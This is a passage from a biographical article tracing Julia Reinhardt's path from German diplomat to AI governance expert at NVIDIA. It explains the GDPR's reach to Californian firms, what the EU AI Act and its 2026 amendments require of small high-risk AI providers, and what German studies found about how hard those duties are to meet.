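# Julia Reinhardt: from German diplomat to AI governance expert

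## Diplomatic career in Rome, Berlin and San Francisco

Julia Reinhardt is a German expert in technology policy. Since April 2024 she has led public policy work in Germany for NVIDIA, the American AI chip maker. She began as a diplomat, then advised companies in California on European law, and later studied how small firms could comply with the European Union's AI rules. Her field, AI governance, covers the laws, standards and company procedures that steer how people build and use AI.

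Most public information about her career comes from short biographies that she or her hosts wrote for fellowships and conferences. They list her jobs in the same order, but their dates are less consistent. This timeline draws mainly on Stiftung Mercator's *Julia Reinhardt*, a page from the German foundation that awarded one of her fellowships, and Atlantik-Brücke's *Julia Reinhardt*, a German-language CV from a Berlin association that promotes ties with the United States.

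- **2002 to 2015, or possibly 2017:** German diplomat in Rome, Berlin and San Francisco
- **From 2015, or about 2017:** consultant on European technology regulation in the San Francisco Bay Area
- **By 2021:** Fellow in Residence at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser
- **August 2022 to July 2023:** Mercator Senior Fellow, with a project on putting AI governance into practice
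- **Around 2023 to 2024:** work on the EU's AI rules and small companies at the European New School of Digital Studies, part of the Viadrina university
- **Since April 2024:** head of public policy for Germany at NVIDIA

### Studies and foreign service

Reinhardt holds a bachelor's and a master's degree in European Studies from Osnabrück University, according to *Julia Reinhardt*, a biography published by RegHorizon, which organises AI policy conferences. She also has a diploma in international relations and public policy from Sciences Po in Paris. RegHorizon treats the diploma as equal to a master's and gives no dates for any of the three qualifications. It describes her as fluent in German, English, French and Italian, with "acceptable" Spanish and Arabic.

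Reinhardt joined the foreign service in 2002, if Stiftung Mercator's dates are right. Germany's Foreign Office trains its diplomats as generalists and moves them every few years between missions abroad and the ministry, often to a new subject. Her career seems to have followed that pattern. According to Atlantik-Brücke, she was posted to Rome and San Francisco and worked on technology policy, the coordination of the German government's EU policy, foreign and security policy, and crisis management in the Near and Middle East. Stiftung Mercator says she also worked in Berlin.

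None of the biographies gives her rank, the years she spent in each city, or the subjects she worked on at each post. "Rome" could mean Germany's embassy to Italy or its embassy to the Holy See. She probably did the EU coordination in Berlin, where the ministries settle their common positions. Her Middle East work, which would explain her Arabic, could also have been a desk job in Berlin, or temporary crisis duty alongside another job.

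### Spokesperson on the West Coast

San Francisco was her last post, and the one she describes most fully. An embassy deals with the host country's national government, while a consulate general works in one region, where it issues passports and visas and handles trade, culture and public relations. Its press officer answers local reporters' questions about the German government's positions, prepares interviews for visiting ministers, corrects errors in the local press and finds audiences for speakers from Germany.

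The current organisation of the German Consulate General in San Francisco gives an idea of the post. According to the consulate's *Consul General and Consulate Departments* (2025), the deputy consul general is responsible for press and cultural affairs, informs the media and the public about Germany, and takes journalists' questions. The deputy also coordinates a network of German institutions in the region, including the Goethe-Institut, the academic exchange service and the German schools in Silicon Valley and Portland. The consulate's district covers Northern California, Oregon, Washington, Alaska, Idaho, Montana, Wyoming, Hawaii and some small Pacific islands.

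Reinhardt describes her job as broader than press work. In *Julia Reinhardt*, a first-person biography for the Berlin AI conference Rise of AI, she writes that she served as Germany's media spokesperson on the US West Coast, built relationships with Silicon Valley companies, start-ups and executives, and created "public-private initiatives", which she does not name. The consulate's 2025 arrangement assigns contact with start-ups and investors to a different official, the economic counsellor. Duties may have been divided less strictly in her time, or she may have reached the companies through events and publicity. Both explanations are plausible for a small mission near Google and Apple.

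The title "spokesperson for Germany on the US West Coast" may be a generous description of one consulate's press officer, or it may mean that her role also covered the district of Germany's other West Coast consulate general, in Los Angeles. No consulate page or press report from those years has been found to confirm her formal title. RegHorizon describes the work more modestly as "outreach and communication for Germany in the Western U.S." It is credible that she did press and public relations work in San Francisco, since the accounts are consistent, but they all seem to originate with her.

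RegHorizon attributes Reinhardt's move into consulting to the network she built in Silicon Valley and her understanding of how the EU makes policy. She built the network during her San Francisco posting. Her understanding of EU policymaking comes partly from her work on the EU law that many Californian companies would soon have to learn.

### The GDPR and her part in it

That law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive that each member state had turned into national law in its own way, whereas a regulation binds everyone in the EU directly. Under the GDPR, an organisation may use personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds, such as the person's consent or a contract with them. People can ask to see the data held on them and in many cases can have it corrected or deleted. A company that suffers a data breach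 generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The most important provision for California was the GDPR's territorial scope, which includes companies with no office in Europe if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

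Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can normally propose EU laws, and it published its draft of the GDPR in January 2012. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, then both had to approve it. Most of the Council's work happens well below the level of ministers. Officials from every member state go through the text article by article in a working party. They refer unresolved issues to the ambassadors in Brussels, who pass any they cannot settle to the ministers. The Council can approve the text by a qualified majority, currently at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

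Each official in the working party speaks on instructions from their national government. In Germany, one ministry takes the lead on each law. For the GDPR it was the interior ministry, but the justice and economics ministries had their own views on data protection. The Foreign Office and the economics ministry share the task of bringing the others to a single position and sending it to Brussels as instructions. A diplomat in EU coordination can therefore work on a law for months without attending the negotiations between member states.

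The GDPR took a long time even by EU standards. Members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments, and the Parliament adopted its position in March 2014. EU governments agreed on theirs in June 2015. With the Commission mediating, the two sides reached a deal that December, and the law passed in April 2016.

Reinhardt worked on some part of the process that produced the GDPR. Stiftung Mercator writes that she took part in "the first drafting of the new EU privacy policy". RegHorizon says she worked "in EU negotiations on GDPR", and MIT Technology Review's *Julia Reinhardt*, a 2021 event biography, uses the same sentence. Taken literally, these descriptions refer to different stages. A first drafting would mean the Commission's preparations before January 2012, when it consulted governments and the public but wrote the text itself, while negotiations would mean the Council's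 later work. However, "first drafting" may be a loose name for the early rounds in the Council, in which case the two versions agree.

Where she did this work is also unclear. Stiftung Mercator lists Rome, Berlin and San Francisco and then writes "where", which could refer to the last city or to all three. Berlin makes the most sense, given the EU coordination on her CV. If so, she was one of many German officials who helped prepare or present Germany's position. No source credits her with a particular article, a seat in the working party or any influence on the final text.

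### When she left the service

According to Stiftung Mercator, Reinhardt left the diplomatic service in 2015 after thirteen years and worked as a consultant from then on. All other sources that give a length put her service at fifteen years, including Atlantik-Brücke and Reinhardt herself in her Rise of AI biography, *Julia Reinhardt*. She kept that figure when she rewrote the biography after joining NVIDIA. Fifteen years from 2002 would put her departure in 2017.

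The 2021 event biography also supports this. In it, MIT Technology Review wrote that she had been consulting in the Bay Area "for four years now", which puts the start at about 2017. The match is weaker than it looks because RegHorizon's undated page has the same phrase, so the text evidently circulated and may have been a year old when the magazine used it. Consulting from 2016 would fit neither version well.

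In its programme guide, the Berlin & Beyond Film Festival (2017), a San Francisco showcase for German-language cinema, thanked four diplomats at the German consulate by name, but not Reinhardt. A consulate's press and culture staff would normally support such an event, so her absence is weak evidence that she had left the post by February 2017. But organisers often leave people out of such lists, and the omission doesn't show whether she left in 2015 or late 2016.

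Both dates could be right. German civil servants can take long unpaid leave without giving up their status, so a diplomat might stop work at a consulate in 2015 and formally resign two years later. There is no evidence that Reinhardt did this, and it is at least as likely that one of the dates is wrong.

The year she left San Francisco affects what work she could have done on the GDPR. Postings normally last three or four years. If hers did and she left in 2015, she would have moved there in 2011 or 2012, and any work on the law in Berlin would have come at the very beginning, as "first drafting" implies. If she left in 2017 after a posting of the same length, she could have followed the Council's talks from Berlin for a year or two before she moved. Either way, she is unlikely to have been working in Berlin during the final bargaining in the second half of 2015.

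### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which dominates the rest of Reinhardt's career, later followed the same route through Brussels. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, several years after she had left government, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties depend on what an AI system is for and how much harm it could do. The act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. High-risk systems include AI that sorts job applicants, rates people's creditworthiness or serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and show that the system conforms to the law before they sell it. Chatbots and deepfakes face a lighter requirement that people know they are dealing with a machine or looking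 at artificial content. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces almost no new obligations. The general-purpose models behind today's chatbots have separate rules. Like the GDPR, the act applies beyond Europe, so a San Francisco start-up that sells a hiring tool to a firm in Munich must comply.

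## Advising Californian companies and the Mozilla fellowship

After leaving the foreign service, Reinhardt stayed in San Francisco and became a consultant on European technology law. Her clients were technology companies and non-profits in the Bay Area, according to RegHorizon. Stiftung Mercator describes the companies as small and medium-sized and lists her subjects as AI, technology policy and privacy. None of her biographies names a client. European Data Portal's *Data Talks* (2021), an announcement for an online talk, has the fullest description of the work. It mentions advice on complying with the GDPR and on the "global privacy patchwork", the different privacy laws a company faces as it sells in more countries.

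Reinhardt had worked on the GDPR as a diplomat, but applying it to a company's customer database takes different skills from negotiating it. Her main credential for applying it is the CIPP/E (Certified Information Privacy Professional/Europe). The International Association of Privacy Professionals, a US trade body, awards it to people who pass a multiple-choice exam. The exam covers the EU's institutions, the GDPR's definitions and legal grounds, people's rights over their data, security, transfers of data out of Europe, and enforcement. It also covers employee monitoring and direct marketing. Candidates don't need a law degree, and the certificate doesn't entitle them to practise law. It shows that the holder knows the rules, but not how well she applies them. Reinhardt also lists a certificate in privacy management, which covers running a company's privacy programme.

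### How the GDPR reaches a company in California

The GDPR applies to companies with no European office if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor them. It covers anyone who is in the EU, whatever their nationality. Payment isn't required, so a free app or a charity's newsletter can qualify, which may be one reason non-profits needed advice.

Regulators look for signs that a company wants European customers, such as prices in euros, a German version of its website, delivery to France or advertisements aimed at Italians. A website that Europeans can open is not enough on its own. In their joint guidance, the EU's data protection authorities give the example of an American tourist who uses a news app in Europe. If the app is aimed only at the US market, this use does not bring its publisher under the law.

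Suppose a twelve-person company in Oakland makes a running app. At first it sells subscriptions in dollars and advertises only in California. A student in Lyon finds the app and signs up. Under the first test, the company is probably still outside the GDPR, because it has done nothing to attract her. Then it translates the app into German and buys advertisements for the Berlin marathon, so it is now offering a service to people in the EU. It also records where runners in Munich go each morning and uses their routes to predict what they will buy. This is monitoring, which would bring the company under the GDPR even if the app were free and only in English. Using the Lyon student's routes in the same way could also have brought the company under the law.

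The company needs a legal ground for each use of the data. For heart rates, which are health data, that will usually mean explicit consent. It must tell users in plain language what it collects. If a runner in Munich asks for a copy of her data, the company normally has a month to answer. It also needs a contract with its cloud provider governing how the provider handles the data. Since the company has no office in the EU, it must appoint a representative there whom users and regulators can contact. The law exempts companies from this last requirement if they handle such data only occasionally and at low risk, but a company whose app logs heart rates every day would not qualify.

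An adviser could also have found problems in contracts with European business customers. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, which more than 5,000 American companies had joined to receive personal data from Europe. Many switched to standard contract clauses and had to assess whether American surveillance law undermined those clauses.

European regulators have few ways to collect fines from an American company with no assets in Europe. In 2022, regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI, a New York facial recognition company, €20 million, but Clearview denied that the GDPR applied to it. The Oakland company is more exposed if it has European customers it wants to keep, or investors who read its contracts.

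### The Mozilla fellowship

By early 2021 Reinhardt was also a Fellow in Residence at the Mozilla Foundation, though the exact dates are uncertain. The foundation's round-up for February and March 2021, *Mozilla Fellowship Awards News* (2021), names her as a fellow, and its round-up for July and August lists her among the current ones, so she held the position for at least about five months. It had ended by the time Stiftung Mercator's profile of her, written for the fellowship she began in August 2022, said she had "recently" done this work.

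Mozilla offered its fellows money, publicity and contacts, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Introducing Our 10 Newest Mozilla Fellows*, which announced the 2020 group. Some fellows, such as Daniel Leufer at the digital rights group Access Now, worked inside another organisation. "In residence" may mean that Reinhardt was attached to Mozilla itself, but Mozilla's announcements don't define the title.

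According to several biographies from that year, she was to research the "opportunities and limitations" of European approaches to trustworthy AI in Silicon Valley, and what those approaches could offer American businesses and advocacy groups.

Mozilla had set out its own idea of trustworthy AI in 2020. It wanted AI to give people agency, meaning some control over how a system treats them, and companies to be accountable when a system causes harm. Mozilla's *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, a later progress report, traces the idea to a worry that a few companies would control AI as one company had once controlled access to the web. The 2020 plan sought change through better habits among developers, new products, consumer demand, and regulation. Reinhardt's project dealt mostly with regulation, although a start-up that adopted European standards before it had to would also be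 an example of better developer habits.

The European approaches were still fairly loose. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission had published voluntary ethics guidelines with seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. In February 2020 the Commission followed with a white paper that proposed binding rules for risky uses. Several people in Mozilla's circle disliked parts of it. The Mozilla Foundation reported that Leufer objected to the Commission's aim of getting more organisations to use AI, because he saw no value in uptake for its own sake. Reinhardt's question was friendlier to business, since it assumed that companies might gain from the rules.

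US companies had little federal AI law to plan around. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how far EU rules spread abroad, describes the first Trump administration as focused on competitiveness, technical leadership and looser regulation, and gives a February 2019 executive order as an example. President Biden did not issue his order on AI until October 2023. A Californian start-up in early 2021 was therefore more likely to face binding AI rules from Brussels than from Washington.

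### Three talks before the AI Act proposal

Reinhardt spoke often in 2021. The organisers' summaries mostly give her topics, and only one attributes specific claims to her.

Her first appearance was at the Mozilla Festival, held from 8 to 19 March, where she led the session *Will new European AI regulation have GDPR-like impact worldwide?* (2021) with Branka Panic of AI for Peace, Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society and Ivana Bartoletti of Deloitte. According to the abstract, the GDPR set standards that inspired privacy laws elsewhere, but not every EU technology policy has had that much influence. The abstract leaves open whether the AI rules would, and raises the question of how they might guide developers outside Europe. The Commission had not yet published its draft, so the panel could only discuss the white paper and guesses about what would follow.

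Reinhardt intended the session partly as research for her fellowship, and told the organisers that she wanted to stay in touch with participants and hear from people around the world. She planned to ask the audience questions throughout, and wrote that she would benefit from "30 reactions just as much as from 3". This was a sensible way to collect ideas, but a self-selected festival audience could not tell her how companies in general saw the rules.

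Later in March she spoke at EmTech Digital, MIT Technology Review's annual AI conference. The Mozilla Foundation's spring round-up gives the title of her talk as "Policies We Need" and lists a Forbes article on the conference that featured her. The title suggests that she made recommendations, but MIT Technology Review's speaker biography gives only her fellowship question.

On 31 March, three weeks before the AI Act proposal, she joined an online talk run by the European Data Portal and the Support Centre for Data Sharing, two EU-backed projects that encourage organisations to publish and share data. (Mozilla later listed the event under 9 April, perhaps when the recording appeared.) The European Data Portal's recap, *A non-EU perspective on EU regulatory activity*, reports her argument that European rules have effects far beyond Europe because people in the EU are a large share of American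 companies' customers. Her main example was the GDPR. She added that fear of breaking European rules had led some American companies to change their products or withdraw them from the European market. She wanted more communication between the EU and the United States to keep products and services moving between them.

### Explaining the draft

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April. Mozilla (2021) welcomed it the same day as an attempt to rein in the harms of AI, but said much remained to be clarified. Reinhardt's work changed as a result, and she spent the following months explaining the proposal to American companies.

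She discussed the proposal on What the Dev, a podcast from the software magazine SD Times, along with its consequences for American businesses and consumers and other forthcoming EU technology laws. With Maximilian Gahntz, another Mozilla fellow, she wrote an explainer of the draft for Mozilla's blog. The magazine of SHRM, the American association of human resources managers, featured her in an article on how the proposal, which classed hiring tools as high-risk, could limit AI in recruitment. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, also featured her work in a project to crowd-source help with complying with the new rules.

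On 25 May she turned to a different subject, joining Felix Kartte of the campaign group Reset and Amber Sinha of India's Centre for Internet and Society on a Mozilla panel about technology platforms and that September's German election. Mozilla Festival's *Big Tech and Germany's Election* describes the issue as whether platforms would deal with misinformation voluntarily or only under threat of laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which was then still a proposal.

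Reinhardt also discussed what the GDPR and AI regulation meant for Silicon Valley with Diksha Dutta, host of the podcast "Voices of the Data Economy". The Ocean Protocol Foundation, which promotes a blockchain-based market for data, paid for the series. The episode has no clear date, but it probably came out in summer 2021, after the AI rules were proposed. Dutta (2023) numbers it 14 in the episode list of *Voices of the Data Economy*, two places after an interview recorded on 9 April 2021, and Mozilla's July and August round-up has an item with almost the same title. In her description of the episode, Dutta calls the AI rules "upcoming"; the draft did not become law for another three years. She says they discussed the GDPR's different effects on Silicon Valley and the challenges of the AI rules, but not what Reinhardt concluded about either.

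### Did American companies leave Europe?

Reinhardt's claim of 31 March is the easiest of her statements to check, and it is true of "some" companies, as she put it. When the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune blocked readers in the EU. Instapaper, a Californian service for saving articles to read later, shut out its European users and let them back in that August. It is harder to establish whether fear was the reason. A publisher with few European readers might block them because it calculates that compliance would cost more than they bring in.

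Janssen, Kesler and colleagues also found evidence of a much larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. They then modelled the market with and without the GDPR, and calculated that in the long run it reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. Much of that loss comes from apps that nobody launched. Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so when fewer try, users lose some successful apps as well as unsuccessful ones.

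The study supports Reinhardt's general point that the law changed what companies offered, but it measures something different. Its apps came from developers all over the world, and an app that disappeared from the store was lost to Americans as well as Europeans. Because the GDPR took effect for everyone on the same day, its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes at the time, including Google's own removals of apps. The drop in new apps is stronger evidence of the law's effect than the exits, since many of the apps that vanished may already have been abandoned. The model doesn't include the value of privacy, so it can't show whether the law did more good than harm.

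Defenders of the GDPR answer that it raised standards well outside Europe, as Reinhardt's festival abstract had argued. California passed its own privacy act in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect, and in August Brazil passed a law closer to the European model. Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide. One important weakness of California's act is that it mostly lets people opt out of the sale of their data, whereas the GDPR requires companies to have a legal ground for using the data at all. A ballot campaign also helped bring about the California act, as did the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users.

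Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this spread of European rules the Brussels effect. A company that wants access to the EU's large market must follow EU rules there, and if running two versions of a product is expensive, it follows them everywhere. The effect is weak where separating the markets is cheap. The newspapers, for example, blocked European readers and changed little for readers at home. The strength of the effect also varies between AI products. A company that trains one large model for all its customers has a reason to build it to the strictest standard, but a firm that sells a hiring tool can document and test the version it sells in the EU and skip that work in the US.

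## Research in Berlin on the AI Act and small companies

Reinhardt spent the next few years on the narrower question of how small companies could carry out the EU AI Act. From August 2022 to July 2023 she was a Mercator Senior Fellow, working on a project called "AI-Governance – From Principles to Practice". According to Stiftung Mercator, she wanted to work between AI companies, the state, civil society and researchers so that Europe's plans to regulate AI would take effect and not end up as "paper tigers".

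The foundation doesn't name a partner institution. Neither the foundation nor her Rise of AI biographies mention a post at the AI Campus Berlin, although that building, shared by AI start-ups, investors and researchers, would have suited the project.

The act was a draft throughout the fellowship. EU governments settled their position in December 2022, the Parliament followed in June 2023, and the two sides reached a deal in December 2023. Meanwhile, ChatGPT had appeared, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models. Some practical advice from this period would have become outdated quickly, although the core duties for high-risk systems were already in the 2021 proposal.

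Her next post was at the European New School of Digital Studies in Frankfurt (Oder), about an hour east of Berlin. In the older version of her Rise of AI biography, she writes that the school let her study how start-ups and small businesses could implement European approaches to AI regulation, so that the rules would have the effect on society "that we hope for". She says this work built on her two fellowships, in which she had studied how small AI companies around the world could prepare. She gives no job title or dates. According to the newer version, Mozilla, Mercator and the school funded her for a total of four years. If those years ran without a break until she joined NVIDIA in April 2024, the Mozilla funding began in spring 2020, almost a year before the first dated mention of that fellowship.

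No paper, article or interview of hers from 2022 to 2024 has been found, so her findings and any recommendations are unknown. The biographies show that she wanted the rules to succeed and thought this depended on whether small companies could follow them. Other researchers have since collected evidence on that point.

### What a small provider must do

A company's duties depend on its role and its system's risk level. A provider develops a system and sells it under its own name, while a deployer uses it. Providers have many more duties, and most AI start-ups are providers.

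Take a Berlin start-up with twenty employees and a turnover of €2 million that sells software for ranking job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use. Before the start-up can sell the software, it must do the following:

- Article 9: identify how the software could harm applicants, reduce those risks, and repeat the exercise as the product changes.
- Article 10: check that the training and test data suit the purpose, and look for bias, such as a pattern of marking down older applicants.
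- Article 11: write technical documentation explaining how it built and tested the software.
- Articles 12 and 13: make the software log events automatically, and give employers instructions that state its accuracy and limits.
- Article 14: design the software so that a recruiter can understand its output and overrule it.
- Article 15: reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
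- Article 17: run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for matters such as testing, design changes and who is responsible for what.
- Articles 43 and 47 to 49: assess whether the software meets the requirements, sign a declaration that it does, add the CE mark and register the product in an EU database.

For hiring software, the company carries out the assessment itself. Many medical devices that contain AI need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Once the product is on sale, the provider has to monitor how it performs, correct faults and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days.

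To find out whether its software treats ethnic groups differently, the start-up may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The act allows the start-up to use this data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and requires it to delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. These conditions are in Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendments; the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces them in full.

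The start-up may also depend on a much larger supplier. If it turns another company's general-purpose chatbot into a hiring tool, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties above. The original company must then give it documentation, technical access and information about known weaknesses, unless that company has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the start-up could have to document a product whose most important component it can't inspect.

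The cost of compliance is uncertain. *Wer nicht wagt, der nicht gewinnt?*, a German study of start-ups and the act by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, quotes a 2021 estimate by Renda and colleagues that a company with 50 employees would spend between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year on compliance for one product. *Making digital regulation work*, a 2025 article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives an estimate for SMEs that starts at about €200,000 a year. The 2021 estimate predates the final law, and a company with 20 employees might spend less than one with 50. But €200,000 would still be a tenth of the Berlin start-up's turnover. A large manufacturer could spread the same work over many products and probably already has a compliance department.

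### Relief for small companies

The act includes several concessions for SMEs, which under the EU definition have fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A start-up majority-owned by a large group generally has to count the group's staff and turnover as its own.

An SME can submit simplified technical documentation, using a template that the Commission must supply and notified bodies must accept. This reduces the paperwork, but the start-up still has to do the testing it has to document. Its quality management system can also be proportionate to the company's size, as long as the level of protection stays the same. Notified bodies must charge smaller companies lower fees, but this doesn't help the hiring start-up, which assesses its own product.

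SMEs also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, normally for free. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests its system under a regulator's guidance before selling it. If it follows that guidance in good faith, the authorities can't fine it under the act for what happens there, but it remains liable for any damage to others. Sandboxes are most useful to a company that can't tell whether its product is high-risk or how to meet a vague requirement.

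They also take time. Gabriele Mazzini, who drafted the act at the European Commission, doubts that companies will want to spend time dealing with authorities, especially if this slows development at the start. In *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, an interview published by the investment firm Brighteye Ventures, Mazzini says the concessions help but don't fundamentally change the burden, because the act doesn't exempt any company based on size. Mazzini would have preferred duties that increase with company size, but concedes that small companies can build harmful systems.

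That concession is the main argument against an exemption. An applicant rejected by biased software is no better off if the company that made it has only twenty people. The counter-argument is that small companies have less capacity to comply. Fraunhofer SIT (2026), a German research institute for IT security, notes that EU technology laws mostly treat companies alike whatever their size, while young firms have little money, few staff and investors who want fast growth. The act compromises by keeping the requirements but making it cheaper to prove that a product meets them.

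The largest financial concession is on fines. For breaches of the high-risk duties, Article 99 sets a ceiling of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A large company faces the higher figure and an SME the lower. The Berlin start-up, with a turnover of €2 million, can therefore be fined at most €60,000 for such a breach. Under the rule for large companies, its ceiling would be €15 million, more than seven times its annual sales. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the ceiling for practically every SME is 3%.

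For a small firm, losing its product or its customers is a greater threat than the €60,000 fine. The fine is much less than the estimated cost of complying, so a founder who considered nothing else might ignore the law. But regulators can also order a company to withdraw a product, and few large employers would buy hiring software from a supplier that can't show it is legal.

### Later deadlines

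The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments to the act entered into force six days earlier (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education and credit, now have until 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). High-risk AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices has until 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, 2026).

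COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the postponement doesn't cover the transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes, which have applied since 2 August 2026.

In the preamble to their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council write that technical standards and national authorities were late, which had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Their reason comes close to Reinhardt's worry about paper tigers. The standards matter because the act uses broad terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without giving a number. A company that follows an official European standard can generally presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. Without one, it has to work out how to comply and hope that the regulator agrees. The OECD article counted about 35 planned standards and estimated that a company needs six to twelve months to implement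 one.

Small companies had asked for more time. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who heads the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, said the act's goals deserved support. But in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, written ten months before the original deadline, he complained that standards, sandboxes and guidance were still missing. Although his association has an obvious interest in delay, lawmakers came to agree with it about the missing standards and authorities.

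The amendments also softened a duty that affects far more companies than the high-risk rules do. Providers and deployers of AI originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. Now they have to take measures to support that knowledge, but needn't guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. Lawmakers also extended the simplified documentation to small mid-caps, which are firms too large to count as SMEs but with fewer than 750 staff.

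### Evidence from German companies

Jarvers, Ullstein and Grossklags (2025), in *Uncertainty as a Primary Barrier for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 21 German SMEs that work with AI, the kind of company that interested Reinhardt. They also conducted 13 interviews with such firms and other people in the industry. Companies lacked time, money and staff, but the researchers identified uncertainty as the main barrier. Definitions were ambiguous, the act's scope was unclear and there was too little guidance. Some companies put off compliance or changed their products to reduce the burden, and many looked for outside experts and certification.

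A company that changes its product by dropping a risky feature is doing roughly what the law intends, but one that only rewrites its product description to avoid the high-risk category is not. The study is better evidence of what the problems are than of how many firms have them. Its sample is too small to show how common either response is, and the companies were describing how they expected to cope with rules that did not yet apply to them.

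The appliedAI study is more useful for numbers. Its researchers used a language model to classify 628 German AI start-ups by risk level, and people then checked the results. The researchers could not classify 69 start-ups because public information was incomplete or the risk level depended on how customers would use the product. They judged 142 of the remaining 559 (25.4%) to be high-risk. Another 147 had only transparency duties, 270 had minimal risk and none had a banned use. In 2021 the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

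The unclassified start-ups don't explain the gap. If none of the 69 were high-risk, the share would still be 22.6%, and if all of them were, it would be 33.6%. A bigger difficulty is that the study classified each start-up by its riskiest use, while the Commission estimated a share of all applications. A company with one high-risk product and four harmless ones would count as one high-risk start-up out of one, but as one high-risk application out of five. So the Commission may have been less wrong than the comparison suggests. For Reinhardt's question, though, the share of companies is the better measure, because a start-up with even one high-risk product needs the full compliance apparatus.

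The figure could also change. The researchers finished before the Commission published its draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. They expected the amendments to make little difference because these mainly moved deadlines. But the final law also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Some start-ups whose AI goes into regulated products may therefore have left the high-risk group, while the hiring start-up is unaffected. The Bavarian digital ministry funded the study as part of a project that helps companies comply, so the institute had some interest in finding that many need help.

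In *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) asked a wider group what was going wrong. The study draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants in September and October 2025. They chose people from small and large companies and from civil society groups to get a range of views. Hacker is a professor at the European New School, where Reinhardt used to work.

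Most participants supported the act's aims. Companies complained about vague definitions, heavy documentation and a disproportionate burden on small firms. The researchers recorded responses such as avoiding high-risk products and "calculated non-compliance", which the low ceiling on fines might encourage. Yet *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper from the same research, concludes that the act itself is "not the main obstacle". Companies struggled most with its overlap with other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services, and small firms often could not tell which rules applied to them.

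That conclusion probably depends on who took part. The participants came from fields such as banking, health care, manufacturing and cars, which already have detailed safety or financial rules. A start-up that sells hiring software must follow the GDPR and discrimination law, but its product has no separate approval process, so the AI Act would make up more of its regulatory burden. Fifteen interviews are too few to show which experience is more typical. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks, so companies with complaints may have been more likely to take part.

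The two German studies also differ on funding. Hacker and colleagues list investor scepticism as one effect of the act, whereas the appliedAI researchers found no difference yet in private funding between high-risk start-ups and others. Investors may be worried but not have changed how they invest, or they may not have looked closely at duties that would not apply for some time.

The studies support Reinhardt's premise that small companies would struggle to put the rules into practice, but give less support to the idea that the companies themselves could do much about it. A start-up can document its data and train its staff, but it can't write a missing European standard or decide which of two overlapping laws takes precedence. The 2026 amendments leave part of the overlap problem to the Commission, which can limit the AI Act's requirements where product safety laws already give equal protection.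 The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. A small company that builds AI into a product covered by those laws may not know exactly what it has to do until then, a year before the duties apply.

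## Public policy work for NVIDIA in Germany

Reinhardt became NVIDIA's Head of Public Policy Germany in April 2024. She had spent several years studying how small companies, many of which use NVIDIA's chips, could follow AI rules. According to Atlantik-Brücke, she keeps in touch from Berlin with federal and state politicians, think tanks and associations. The work is similar to a diplomat's, except that she represents a company to the German government. People in such jobs follow planned laws, explain their employer's products to officials and argue for changes.

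In her Rise of AI biography, Reinhardt writes that her work at NVIDIA focuses on how countries can weigh AI's benefits against its drawbacks as they pursue economic, social and environmental goals. She doesn't say what she asks governments to do. The conference introduces her as a speaker under her NVIDIA title.

Germany's lobby register gives more detail, mostly about the company. NVIDIA still named Reinhardt as a lobbyist when it updated its entry on 19 August 2026, the latest evidence that she holds the post. The entry sets out NVIDIA's positions but does not show which of them she helped to write.

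### What the lobby register requires

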